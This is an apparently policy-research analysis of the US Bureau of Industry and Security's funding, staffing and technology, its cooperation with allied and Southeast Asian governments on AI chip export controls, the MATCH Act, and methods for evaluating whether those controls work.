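The 2026 committee figures come from two Export Compliance Daily articles, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS received $44 million of the $112 million increase it wanted, and the president signed the law almost four months into the fiscal year. The House and Senate figures are much closer this time. The government is currently funded by a stopgap law, which generally holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. The law expires on December 11, 2026, and *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (Cole, 2026) proposes to extend it.

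The longer Congress takes, the less of the fiscal year BIS has left for hiring. BIS added 76 enforcement positions in the 11 years to 2024 and is now asking for 370 at once. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would give BIS no deadline for spending $180 million of its money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would do this for only $94 million. Because BIS has to recruit and train hundreds of agents, that difference may matter more than the $36 million gap between the two bills' totals.

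BIS may be unable to spend money that Congress has appropriated. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funds, 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Democratic senators called the move illegal.

### Investigators or engineers

Enforcement would get $179 million (83%) of the $215 million increase for 2027. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, and $20 million for investigations that support tariffs.

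The law firm Sheppard Mullin objects to this balance in *More Guards, No Guides*, which describes the increase as "focused almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support". Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise warns that BIS is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Quicker answers benefit the government as well as exporters. A small distributor that can't get an answer about a suspicious buyer may give up the sale or take the risk.

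Kessler says the agents are needed because enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle", and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. He thinks the unit should be orders of magnitude larger. The difficulty of detecting diversion partly supports him. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, added that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. They might, but fines are a poor way to judge them. BIS can collect large fines from an established American or German company, while a front company in Malaysia can close before BIS fines it. Agents who had to cover their salaries with fines would have a reason to neglect front companies.

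More agents also create more work for engineers. An engineer has to calculate whether a seized server needed a license, and may have to testify for the prosecution. If BIS hired everyone it asked for, it would add almost ten enforcement staff for each new technical expert. Kessler says the 38 experts would support enforcement, so they may not shorten the wait for ordinary licenses much.

The remote-access rule makes the imbalance worse because it adds license requirements, and BIS asked for the money months before the rule appeared. Agents can investigate a data center that rents out chips without a license, but they can't decide license applications.

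Correcting the balance would be cheap. The 38 technical positions cost about $308,000 each, compared with $486,000 for each new agent or support specialist. At about $308,000 each, replacing the 15 lost licensing officers would cost $4.6 million a year, about 2% of the requested increase.

More funding may not be enough to attract chip engineers, who can probably earn far more in the industry they would regulate. Congress could help by speeding up hiring. When it gave BIS emergency money after Russia invaded Ukraine, it let the agency appoint temporary staff outside the usual competitive process, and BIS later moved 56 of them into permanent positions. Outside advisers are another source of expertise. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would create technical advisory committees on chips and AI and make the Commerce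 Department publish the standards licensing officers should apply under a presumption of denial. Advisers from industry know the products best, but some would work for companies the rules affect.

### Spreadsheets, databases and AI

Better software could reduce the number of people BIS needs. In 2022 CSIS interviewed more than 50 officials, executives and technology experts and found that the agency's analysts worked mainly with Google searches and old versions of Excel. The main trade database held tens of billions of records but was so unreliable that the same search, run twice in a row, could return different results. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it.

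CSIS thought modest investments could make analysts five to ten times as productive. Raising the share of their time spent on analysis from 20% to 80% would give them four times as many hours for it, so a five- to tenfold gain would also require them to analyze faster. Either way, analysts would find more suspicious companies, and BIS was already short of agents to visit those it knew about. CSIS therefore estimated the cost of the software and the agents together.

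| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| New technology and staff for data analysis, for five years | $25.0 million |
| 48 more enforcement positions | $18.4 million |
| Classified office space for them | $1.2 million |
| Total | $44.6 million |

The technology would cost $125 million over the five years. Its annual cost is about an eighth of the increase BIS now wants.

GAO reported in 2025 that BIS officers process license applications in an unclassified system called CUESS, while reviewers at Defense, State and Energy use a classified one called USXPORTS. Applications pass from CUESS to USXPORTS, but documents that BIS has uploaded don't automatically go with them. BIS told GAO that changing CUESS to transfer these documents would help, as would a single classified portal for all reviewers. BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernizing its systems more broadly.

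Representative Crow's *H.R. 4920* (2025) called for BIS to adopt modern data analysis and buy more commercial data. In June 2026, Crow's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposed replacing the agency's main systems with a single one by fiscal 2030. The proposal suggests the old systems were still in use almost four years after the CSIS study.

There is little public evidence that BIS uses AI much in its own work. In his July testimony, Kessler asked for agents and engineers but did not mention AI tools for them. Bloomberg did report on one new system, which helps Kessler check and block individual licenses.

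AI models could now do much of what CSIS wanted in 2022, such as searching foreign registries under several spellings or alerting an analyst when a Chinese company buys an approved customer. In the workload model, a tool that cut a routine application from two hours to one would have reduced the number of reviewers needed in 2023 by about 23. But a model can't search a classified site without access, and prosecutors need to show where each fact came from. BIS would also need people to sort through the extra false alarms.

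### Intelligence analysts inside BIS

Another proposal is to place intelligence staff inside BIS. The Central Intelligence Agency currently has a nonvoting seat on the committee that first hears disputes over licenses. BIS also takes part in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort with the Justice Department to stop foreign governments from acquiring sensitive technology. Both arrangements help once officials are examining a particular application or suspect.

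An analyst who worked at BIS every day could check a new buyer against intelligence files before anyone had a reason to open a case. The analyst would also learn which details matter to a licensing officer, such as a shared phone number or an unexplained change of owner. Officers could ask the analyst questions in person, which would be faster than using the agency's outdated systems.

The arrangement needs secure offices and people with clearances on both sides. Secret information would still be difficult to use in court, so the analysts would be most useful for licenses, Entity List decisions and choosing where to inspect. Their home agencies may also be reluctant to give up good people. A small team covering only AI chips and chipmaking machines would be a sensible trial.

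### Would more people produce better control?

The simplest explanation for the slower licenses is that BIS lost staff, and the figures fit this well. Export Administration had about 204 people at the end of fiscal 2024. Dividing the 2023 applications among them gives 186 each. If 40 people left and nobody replaced them, 164 remained, and the 30,500 applications of 2025 also come to 186 each. On these figures, each remaining employee handled as many applications as before.

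The match is partly luck. Many people in Export Administration don't review licenses, and some of the 40 didn't leave until after fiscal 2025 ended, so productivity during that year was probably lower than the calculation implies.

Bloomberg's sources also blame senior officials. They say Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did, and that Lutnick often demands the final word. When companies complain about delays, Kessler reportedly tells them to call him to get a license approved. The person familiar with BIS denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that tighter control had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended the "hands-on approach" as an end to rubber-stamping.

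BIS processed about 122 applications per working day in 2025, so one person's time is a severe limit. Kessler would need about six hours a day to spend three minutes on each application, or three hours a day to spend 15 minutes on one in ten. In either case, hiring more licensing officers would get applications to him faster but would not speed up his review.

Some of the delay clearly did not come from a lack of staff. More analysts could not have processed licenses after an instruction to stop, and they would not have got the approved Entity List additions published.

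BIS could settle much of the argument by publishing how long applications spend with the licensing officer, with other departments, in the dispute process and with political appointees. BIS needs more officers if most of the 62 days pass before an officer makes a recommendation, and fewer required approvals if most pass afterward. Warren asked in July 2026 whether Kessler was reviewing applications personally and whether the dispute committees were meeting regularly, but the average time at each stage would be harder to contest than his answer.

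Hiring is more likely to help in enforcement. Agents don't normally need the under secretary's approval to visit a warehouse, and BIS already has more leads than it can follow, so another team should produce more checks whoever is in charge. The effect of a failed check is less certain. Agents can recommend an Entity List addition or a prosecution, but if the administration is holding back listings, the company can keep buying.

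## Working with other governments

BIS wants Congress to fund 65 overseas officers, but they could not inspect a Malaysian data center without the Malaysian government's consent. American agents have no police powers abroad, and local law determines which records a company must show them. Officers in Malaysia would also not see the rest of the route the chips take, from factories in Taiwan through server builders elsewhere in Asia to resellers in Singapore.

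A willing host government can do things BIS can't. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, which suggests the chips were never installed there.

### What a partner needs

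A customs officer in a third country can stop a truckload of servers bound for China only if local law covers reexports. Many governments control mainly the goods that international groups have agreed to list. The main group for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus among its 42 members, which include Russia. A chip that only American rules restrict may therefore pass legally through a third country.

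Customs officers have to recognize controlled goods even when declarations are vague and customs codes are broad. Customs agencies usually have to keep company data confidential, so a government needs legal authority to share company names and quantities with its partners.

No one country's records are enough to trace AI servers from export to installation, so governments need to share them. Suppose Taiwan's customs service records 1,000 servers leaving for Malaysia in a year, but Malaysian customs records only 950 arriving. The other 50 may still be in transit, or the exporter may have lied about where they were going. Malaysian customs also records 300 leaving again with permits, so 650 should still be in the country. If Malaysian data centers report only 500 installed, 150 are missing.

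The partner also needs a reason to cooperate. Chips that end up in China do Malaysia no obvious harm, while data centers have brought it nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on chips leaving | Permits for listed strategic goods, including some in transit | Permits for all high-performance American AI chips since July 2025 | Permits for listed high-tech goods and for sales to listed companies |
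| Recent action | Fraud charges against three men in February 2025 | Police investigation since April 2025 | Listing of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 |
| Main weakness | Often has to prove that somebody lied | Doesn't know who has the chips | A list of names doesn't catch front companies |
| Main reason to act | Reputation as a trading hub | Chips for its data centers | Reliance on American arms and chip customers |

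Singapore's ministers say the country has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but they won't tolerate companies that evade those controls by deception. Prosecutors there therefore charged the three men with fraud, alleging that they misled server suppliers about who would use the machines. But a reseller who sells servers on and never lies to the supplier may have broken American law without committing fraud in Singapore. Police are still investigating Megaspeed, also over false declarations, according to Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*.

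Malaysia has the stronger law but less information about where chips go. Since July 14, 2025, anyone who exports, transships or moves a high-performance American AI chip through Malaysia has needed a permit, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone was deceived. But permit records cover only the people who apply. Malaysian police began investigating in April 2025 whether smugglers were using the country as a transit hub or working through local front companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that nineteen months later, the trade ministry and customs were still trying to determine whether chips imported by Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate had left the country.

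On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how Washington expected his officials to enforce the rules without the names. Malaysia could also gather some of the information itself. It has 117 approved data center projects, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Inspecting all of them once a year would take about 7,000 hours at the 60 hours per inspection assumed earlier for a large site, which is less than the work of five full-time inspectors. Some of the projects probably aren't built yet.

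Taiwan holds the records that BIS most lacks, which cover servers shipped directly from Taiwan to other Asian countries. Its government added Huawei to its export control list six years after Washington did, and after the Sophgo affair. An earlier listing would not have stopped Sophgo, because Sophgo ordered the chips in its own name. Taiwanese prosecutors can move fast when the harm is to Taiwan. In August 2025 they charged three people under the National Security Act with stealing TSMC's trade secrets, weeks after the case became public.

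### How long the Netherlands and Japan took

The difficulty for the US government with chipmaking equipment is that companies in allied countries can sell it legally. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that American officials persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel a license to ship this equipment to SMIC. That required only one decision about one customer, and it took much longer to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to write new regulations.

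| Equipment | US control in force | Partner's control in force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking tools | October 7, 2022 | Japan, July 23, 2023 | 289 days |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | October 7, 2022 | Netherlands, September 1, 2023 | 329 days |
| Two older ASML machines | November 17, 2023 | Netherlands, September 7, 2024 | 295 days |

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly struck a deal on January 27, 2023, 112 days after the American rule. Japan's regulation took effect 177 days after the deal, and the Netherlands' took effect 217 days after it. Counting from the American rule, putting the controls into law took longer than agreeing on them, although the talks had begun before October 2022.

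The third lag mattered less than the first two, during which Dutch and Japanese companies could legally keep selling most of their equipment. By the third, the United States had already claimed authority over the two machines because they contained American parts, so ASML needed an American license to send them to advanced Chinese factories. In 2024 the Dutch government replaced that requirement with its own.

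CSIS notes that even after 2023, allied controls didn't entirely match the American ones. It thinks Chinese factories probably bought equipment early because they expected more controls, so a slow negotiation with allies can prompt early buying, just as a hint about a coming chip rule can.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods but no equivalent of BIS. Authorities in the 27 member states issue licenses and investigate violations, so counting the people who do this work means adding up 27 national staffs, many of whom also handle weapons. A member state can add its own control, as the Netherlands did for ASML's machines, and other members can then apply it to goods leaving their territory. The EU can also extend the common list, and in November 2025 it added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment without waiting for the Wassenaar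 Arrangement's members to agree.

Britain can act faster because it needs only its own government's agreement. The Export Control Joint Unit, which draws on several departments, decides on licenses, and the tax and customs authority enforces them. Britain introduced national controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology in April 2024. The most useful step against AI chip diversion would probably be to check European distributors and data centers before smugglers driven out of Southeast Asia turn to them.

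### What persuades a partner

Data is the easiest incentive to offer other governments, and Malaysia has asked for it. American law keeps licensing information confidential but lets the commerce secretary release it in the national interest. BIS will also have more to share now that shipments to Malaysia need a license or a report. It still won't have complete records of earlier shipments, which Nvidia and the server builders would have to supply.

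The State Department pays to train foreign customs and licensing officers through a long-running program on export control and border security. Training helps officers deal with a suspicious server they have already found, but it does little to help a ministry work out which warehouses to search. The number of officers trained is also a poor measure of how many chips they stop.

Easier licensing is a reward for governments that have already imposed controls. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It did not exempt equipment from Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan or South Korea. Singapore now wants something similar for chips. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions,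 seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to the prospect of a country-wide license requirement. On July 4, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia introduced its permits ten days later. Malaysia was also negotiating over American tariffs that month, so the chip threat may not have been the only reason. Ang reports that the day after the November 2026 rule imposing the requirement came out, Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised to "more closely scrutinize" companies, especially data centers. It will take months to see whether inspections follow. Indonesia had already raided Megaspeed's office for the FBI but got the same license requirement as everyone else, so other governments may conclude that cooperation brings them little benefit.

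Threatened penalties worked most clearly with China itself. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government blocked an end-use check for 60 days, it would put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company to the Entity List. By mid-December, Chinese officials had allowed enough checks for BIS to take 25 organizations off the unverified list. Russian officials had not cooperated, and BIS moved nine Russian organizations to the Entity List. Both governments knew which companies faced penalties, when the penalties would apply and exactly how to get them lifted. BIS's November 2026 warning to countries that tolerate evasion is much vaguer, and a government can't easily tell how many missing servers would count as toleration.

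### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress also want to set a deadline for allies. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026, concerns chipmaking equipment. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the act closes the gap between American and allied controls.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have American officials begin talks with allied governments at once and list the equipment and Chinese factories that matter most within 60 days. After 150 days they would have to certify that each supplier country had matched the American controls, or name those that hadn't. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

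If a country missed the deadline, BIS would have to impose American controls on its equipment and on servicing that equipment in the listed factories. The controls would cover any foreign machine that contains even a small amount of controlled American content, or chips presumed to be made with American technology, which probably means nearly every modern machine. The servicing ban matters because it would affect machines China already has. If an ally later adopted matching controls, BIS could lift the American ones.

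Japan took 289 days to align in 2023 and the Netherlands took 329, so both would have missed even the extended deadline of 240 days. They might be quicker now, since both have regulations they can amend. The deadline would also give Chinese factories at least five months to stock up. Before officials can use the extension, the bill requires them to report what they have done to prevent this stockpiling.

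Sponsors have weakened the bill since April. Tom's Hardware reports that an early amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips, but kept a ban on selling China ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill along with other export control measures. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

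The defense bill released on December 8, which isn't yet law, contains a softer version. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies are currently allowed to export to China.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that the act would make American policy on chipmaking equipment almost impossible to change. That has an advantage for allies, because a future administration couldn't easily trade the controls away after allies had given up sales to match them. Under the original text, though, the act would have expired after five years.

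### The partners' objections

The Dutch government argues that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which gains from a quarrel between allies, but the objections are public and easy to understand. A Dutch member of parliament called the bill "disastrous for ASML", and two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

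Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade chief, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls have no leakage. He may be right about illegal exports, but the bill's sponsors object mainly to legal ones, so better European enforcement wouldn't satisfy them. To settle the dispute, the two sides must agree on which machines China should be able to buy.

In Southeast Asia the main complaint is uncertainty. Malaysia has faced three changes in American policy in 22 months: the Diffusion Rule's caps in January 2025, their abandonment that May, and the license requirement of November 2026. On November 18, the day before the license requirement took effect, Johari said his government would notify the 117 data center projects once Washington had officially told it what the rule required.

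The crackdown began to hurt investment before BIS filed the rule. By November 13, three days before the filing, bankers told Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of the financing deals for new data centers in Malaysia had stalled. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

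BIS has good reason not to announce its rules months ahead, because buyers would stock up. But it could brief a partner's customs service in confidence a week or two before a rule takes effect and give it a contact who can answer questions. Some of those briefings might leak, but a customs service that first learns of a rule from the news can do little to enforce it in the first days, when smugglers have the most reason to hurry.

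## Setting up an evaluation

Whether an export control works depends on its purpose, and American officials have given several purposes for these controls since 2022. Even if customs officers stopped every suspicious server in a rule's first week, that alone would not show whether the rule worked.

### One control, several goals

A chip control might aim to keep chips from the Chinese military, slow China's leading AI developers, preserve an American lead or make computing more expensive for Chinese buyers. The same control can do well on one of these goals and badly on another.

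Take a hypothetical case in which Chinese buyers want a million advanced AI chips a year and an export control cuts the supply to 100,000. A developer that planned to train its next model on 200,000 chips would have to train a smaller one, but a military laboratory that needs 2,000 could probably still get them all. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that Chinese military and affiliated institutions bought H100s in small batches from sellers inside China despite the controls.

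Higher prices can be equally misleading. After the October 2023 rule, some Chinese online stores sold Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers and designers, for $5,500 to $6,900, about triple Nvidia's price. Those prices would count as success if the goal were simply to raise costs, but CSIS points out that the buyers were mostly consumers.

American developers' lead over China depends on progress in both countries. It could grow because of American discoveries even if the controls did nothing, or shrink even though the controls had slowed China down.

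### What officials said they wanted

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. His policy of strict controls on a few technologies became known as "small yard, high fence", which the Asia Society also calls the Sullivan Doctrine. The stated justification for the early chip rules was narrower and based on weapons, military power and surveillance.

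The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the goal of spreading AI to users who posed no security concern while keeping it from strategic competitors, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A fee like this gives the government a financial reason to want more sales.

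By July 2026 Kessler described BIS's mission in largely economic terms, as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy". Miller Chevalier also sees export controls being used increasingly as a foreign policy tool in 2025 and early 2026. The suspension of the affiliates rule during the rare earths truce fits that description.

Some proposals have conflicting goals. An April 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, would make it American policy to crowd Chinese AI chips out of their home market with American ones and to stop China from accumulating nearly as much computing power as the United States. Selling American chips to China serves the first goal but adds to the computing power that the second is meant to limit.

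Evaluators should judge an export control against the goal officials gave when they issued it, and report separately on any newer goal. Otherwise an administration can wait for the results and then pick the goal that fits those results.

Evaluators can't judge whether export controls met their goal if nobody wrote the goal down clearly. For GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), auditors went through nearly 300 press releases to work out what the government wanted from its measures against Russia. When they asked the agencies directly, officials gave answers that did not appear in any agency document.

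### From inspections to AI capability

Between an inspection in Malaysia and a weaker AI model in China there are several steps, and each needs its own indicator.

| Step | Indicator | Why success may not carry over to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | End-use checks completed per year | Inspectors may visit honest companies while smugglers change routes |
| Access to chips | Controlled chips reaching China per year, in H100-equivalents | Developers can rent chips abroad or buy Huawei's |
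| Computing power | H100-equivalents available to Chinese developers from all sources | Developers can learn to train good models with less |
| AI capability | Months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on the same tests | The military may not need the best model |

Measuring every step helps an evaluator find where a control is failing. If fewer controlled chips reach China but Chinese computing power keeps growing, officials should look at rented and domestic chips before they hire more inspectors. If computing power stops growing and Chinese models still catch up, more chip enforcement may not help much.

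The military goal needs its own indicator, because 2,000 chips in a military laboratory would hardly show up in national totals. One candidate is the share of AI systems in Chinese military contracts that use controlled chips. The Georgetown study was a small start on this, covering 24 contracts.

Congress could easily end up measuring only the last step, China's AI capabilities. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47–0 for a report on them, according to Roll Call (2026). Such a report could show how good Chinese AI is, but estimating how good it would have been without the controls would take more work.

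### What a $324 million penalty total measures

Kessler told Congress that BIS's monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which he presented as evidence that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". The increase is evidence of activity, but penalty totals are a flawed measure even of that.

A single large case can outweigh all the others combined. Kessler listed three settlements from the year before his testimony: $252 million from Applied Materials, $95 million from Cadence Design Systems and the $36 million from Bosch described earlier. Applied Materials owed nearly 16 times the total for 2024. The cases concerned chipmaking equipment, chip design software, and Bosch's sensors and car software, so none of the $383 million was for diverting AI chips. His one AI chip example, the alleged server-smuggling scheme, had led to an indictment rather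 than a settlement.

Penalties also arrive late, as the Bosch case showed, so a year's total is weak evidence of what companies were doing that year. A rising total could mean that BIS is catching more violators, that more companies are breaking the rules, or that BIS has finished a few large old cases. The total would be close to zero whether everyone obeyed the rules or BIS stopped investigating.

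Kessler has a reasonable argument about deterrence. He says too many companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business, and Applied Materials' $252 million settlement may well change that. BIS could test this by using the random checks described earlier to see whether the share of missing servers falls after large fines. The effect is likely to be strongest at companies with a lot to lose, and weak at front companies that plan to close in six months.

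### How BIS evaluates its controls

BIS has a framework for evaluating controls, which it developed to comply with the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. The act makes agencies list the policy questions they want to answer, the data and methods they will use, and the obstacles they expect. Coyne sets out the framework in five steps:

1. Identify whether the United States is acting alone, with a few partners or through an international group.
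2. Identify the objective, which is either limiting access or promoting it.
3. Establish whether the review comes before or after the control takes effect.
4. Choose questions, then collect and analyze data to answer them.
5. Decide whether to implement the control, revise it or leave it alone.

Before a control takes effect, analysts study who makes the product and its key components, and whether a foreign supplier or a different technology could replace it. They project the effects on national security and on American and allied companies. They also consider how hard the rule will be to enforce and how people might evade it. A good forecast of evasion would have helped in 2022, when officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip around the first rule.

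After new controls take effect, analysts look at legal trade, transshipment, smuggling and the target country's own chip production. They also look at changes in American market share and innovation. Finally, they check whether companies understood the wording of the controls, how license applications changed and whether enough time has passed to see an effect.

These are sensible questions, but some of the tests are too easy to pass. One test is whether the control ended legal trade with the restricted countries, which a strict ban does almost by definition. The two objectives are also too broad, since "limiting access" covers all the goals discussed above except perhaps raising costs. An analyst could follow every step without finding out whether the control was supposed to hinder the military or the whole Chinese AI industry.

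BIS's example of promoting access has a more serious weakness, because it includes work that would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway. In 2024 BIS removed some license requirements for Australia and Britain to support AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Coyne's slides then list defense contracts, including a $3 billion award for work on Trident missile systems in the United States and Britain, but British submarines have carried Trident since the 1990s. The same slide also mentions a missile that Lockheed Martin was prepared to develop in Britain. That is a better example because the company said AUKUS had made the necessary technology sharing possible.

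### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

Industry and members of Congress have asked for a fuller evaluation. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called for a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the chip controls protect national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). A year later Representatives Greg Stanton and Darrell Issa introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*.

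The bill would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, working with BIS and the director of national intelligence. For each control, the bureau would have to state the original goal and whether any allies had adopted the control. It would then have to analyze the effects on:

- China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
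- China's ability to develop, make and buy advanced chips
- the revenue and market share of China's chip industry
- Chinese AI, including computing capacity and use of models
- American companies' revenue and market share, and whether lost sales went to allied or Chinese competitors
- America's long-term technological leadership

The bureau would also have to judge whether each control has met its stated security objective and still meets it, and whether foreign substitutes have undermined it. It would then name the most successful controls, along with any that failed to constrain China and disproportionately harmed American industry.

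These questions are much more specific than those in the BIS framework. The question about lost sales is especially useful, because a sale that an American company loses to a Dutch one has very different consequences from a sale it loses to Huawei.

The bureau may be unable to measure the effect of each control separately, because the controls on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment overlap in time and all affect how much computing power China has. If Huawei makes fewer chips than expected, the bureau may be unable to tell how much of the shortfall came from a lack of memory and how much from a lack of equipment. It would do better to evaluate some controls as a group.

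| | BIS framework | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Not explicitly required | Implied by "impact", but not explicitly required |
| Thresholds for success | None | None |
| Evaluator | BIS, which also writes the rules | State Department intelligence bureau, with BIS's help |
| Timing | Repeatable, with no fixed dates | One report after 360 days |

The bill does better on independence, but the State Department reviews license applications and votes on Entity List additions, so its intelligence bureau would be judging some of the department's own decisions. Funding is also a concern, because the bill as introduced provides none. GAO found that a different State office, that of the chief economist, had stopped analyzing the Russia measures by May 2025 because it lacked resources.

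Members of Congress who disagree about the controls could all support learning more about them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the evaluation requirement 43–0 on April 22, 2026, a week after its introduction, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June, Stanton proposed adding the same kind of report to the annual defense bill in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The chip measures that got the most attention in the December defense bill are the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, but the text runs to more than 4,000 pages, as Shepardson and Freifeld note, so it may also contain reporting requirements that got less attention. If Congress doesn't pass the evaluation requirement by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

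### Preparing before the rule takes effect

Many problems in evaluating a control are much easier to fix before officials issue it. Evaluators first need a baseline from before buyers started reacting. Suppose China normally imports 100 units of a product a month. Buyers hear about a coming ban and import 160 a month in the three months before it takes effect, and imports then fall to 70. That is a 56% fall from those three months, but only a 30% fall from normal trade. The percentages on BIS's customs slides have a different flaw, because they start from November 2023, after BIS had published the rule.

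Even a good baseline doesn't show what would have happened later without the control. To estimate the effect of sanctions, GAO compared Russia's economy with a weighted mix of other countries' economies, including those of Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, that together had resembled Russia's before 2022. Russia's growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than that of the mix, but GAO could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of the war. Evaluating chip controls is harder still, because no mix of other countries resembles China's AI industry. Analysts could partly solve this by forecasting Chinese chip imports and computing power without the rule, and depositing the forecast with GAO before the rule comes out so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.

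Officials also need customs codes that separate controlled goods from others. The American code for graphics processors dates from January 2024, 15 months after the first chip rule, so it provides no data from before the rule for comparison. But a new code for one product may warn buyers that a control is coming. The US government could avoid this by regularly creating narrow codes for whole families of advanced technology, most of which it never intends to control. Reporting requirements, such as the one for American-owned data centers in Malaysia, can provide data that customs codes miss.

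The timing of a review should depend on what it measures. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That is long enough to see whether shipments stop, but chips bought before a ban keep working for years, so the effect on AI capability may take longer to appear. Waiting five years to judge the controls would be worse, because AI is improving quickly. A sensible compromise is to review everything each year and treat early findings on capability as provisional.

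The evaluator should not be the office that wrote the rule or one that needs good results for its next budget request. Kessler, for example, cited the penalty figures while asking for more money. BIS would still have to supply much of the data, so an outside evaluator needs a legal right to see it.

### Deciding in advance what would change the rule

GAO found that Commerce had analyzed how much the controls raised Russia's costs but had not set a target, such as a particular percentage increase. Without a target, officials can describe almost any increase as progress. GAO recommended that Commerce set targets, and Commerce agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) had already found that agencies assessed the effects of sanctions without determining whether the sanctions worked.

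The SCALE Act is one example of a preset threshold. It would have Commerce set a yearly performance limit for chips sold to China, no higher than 110% of the performance of the best Chinese chip in mass production. A Chinese chip would count only if enough were made to meet a quarter of estimated demand in China and the other restricted countries. If no Chinese chip qualified, Commerce would deny every application.

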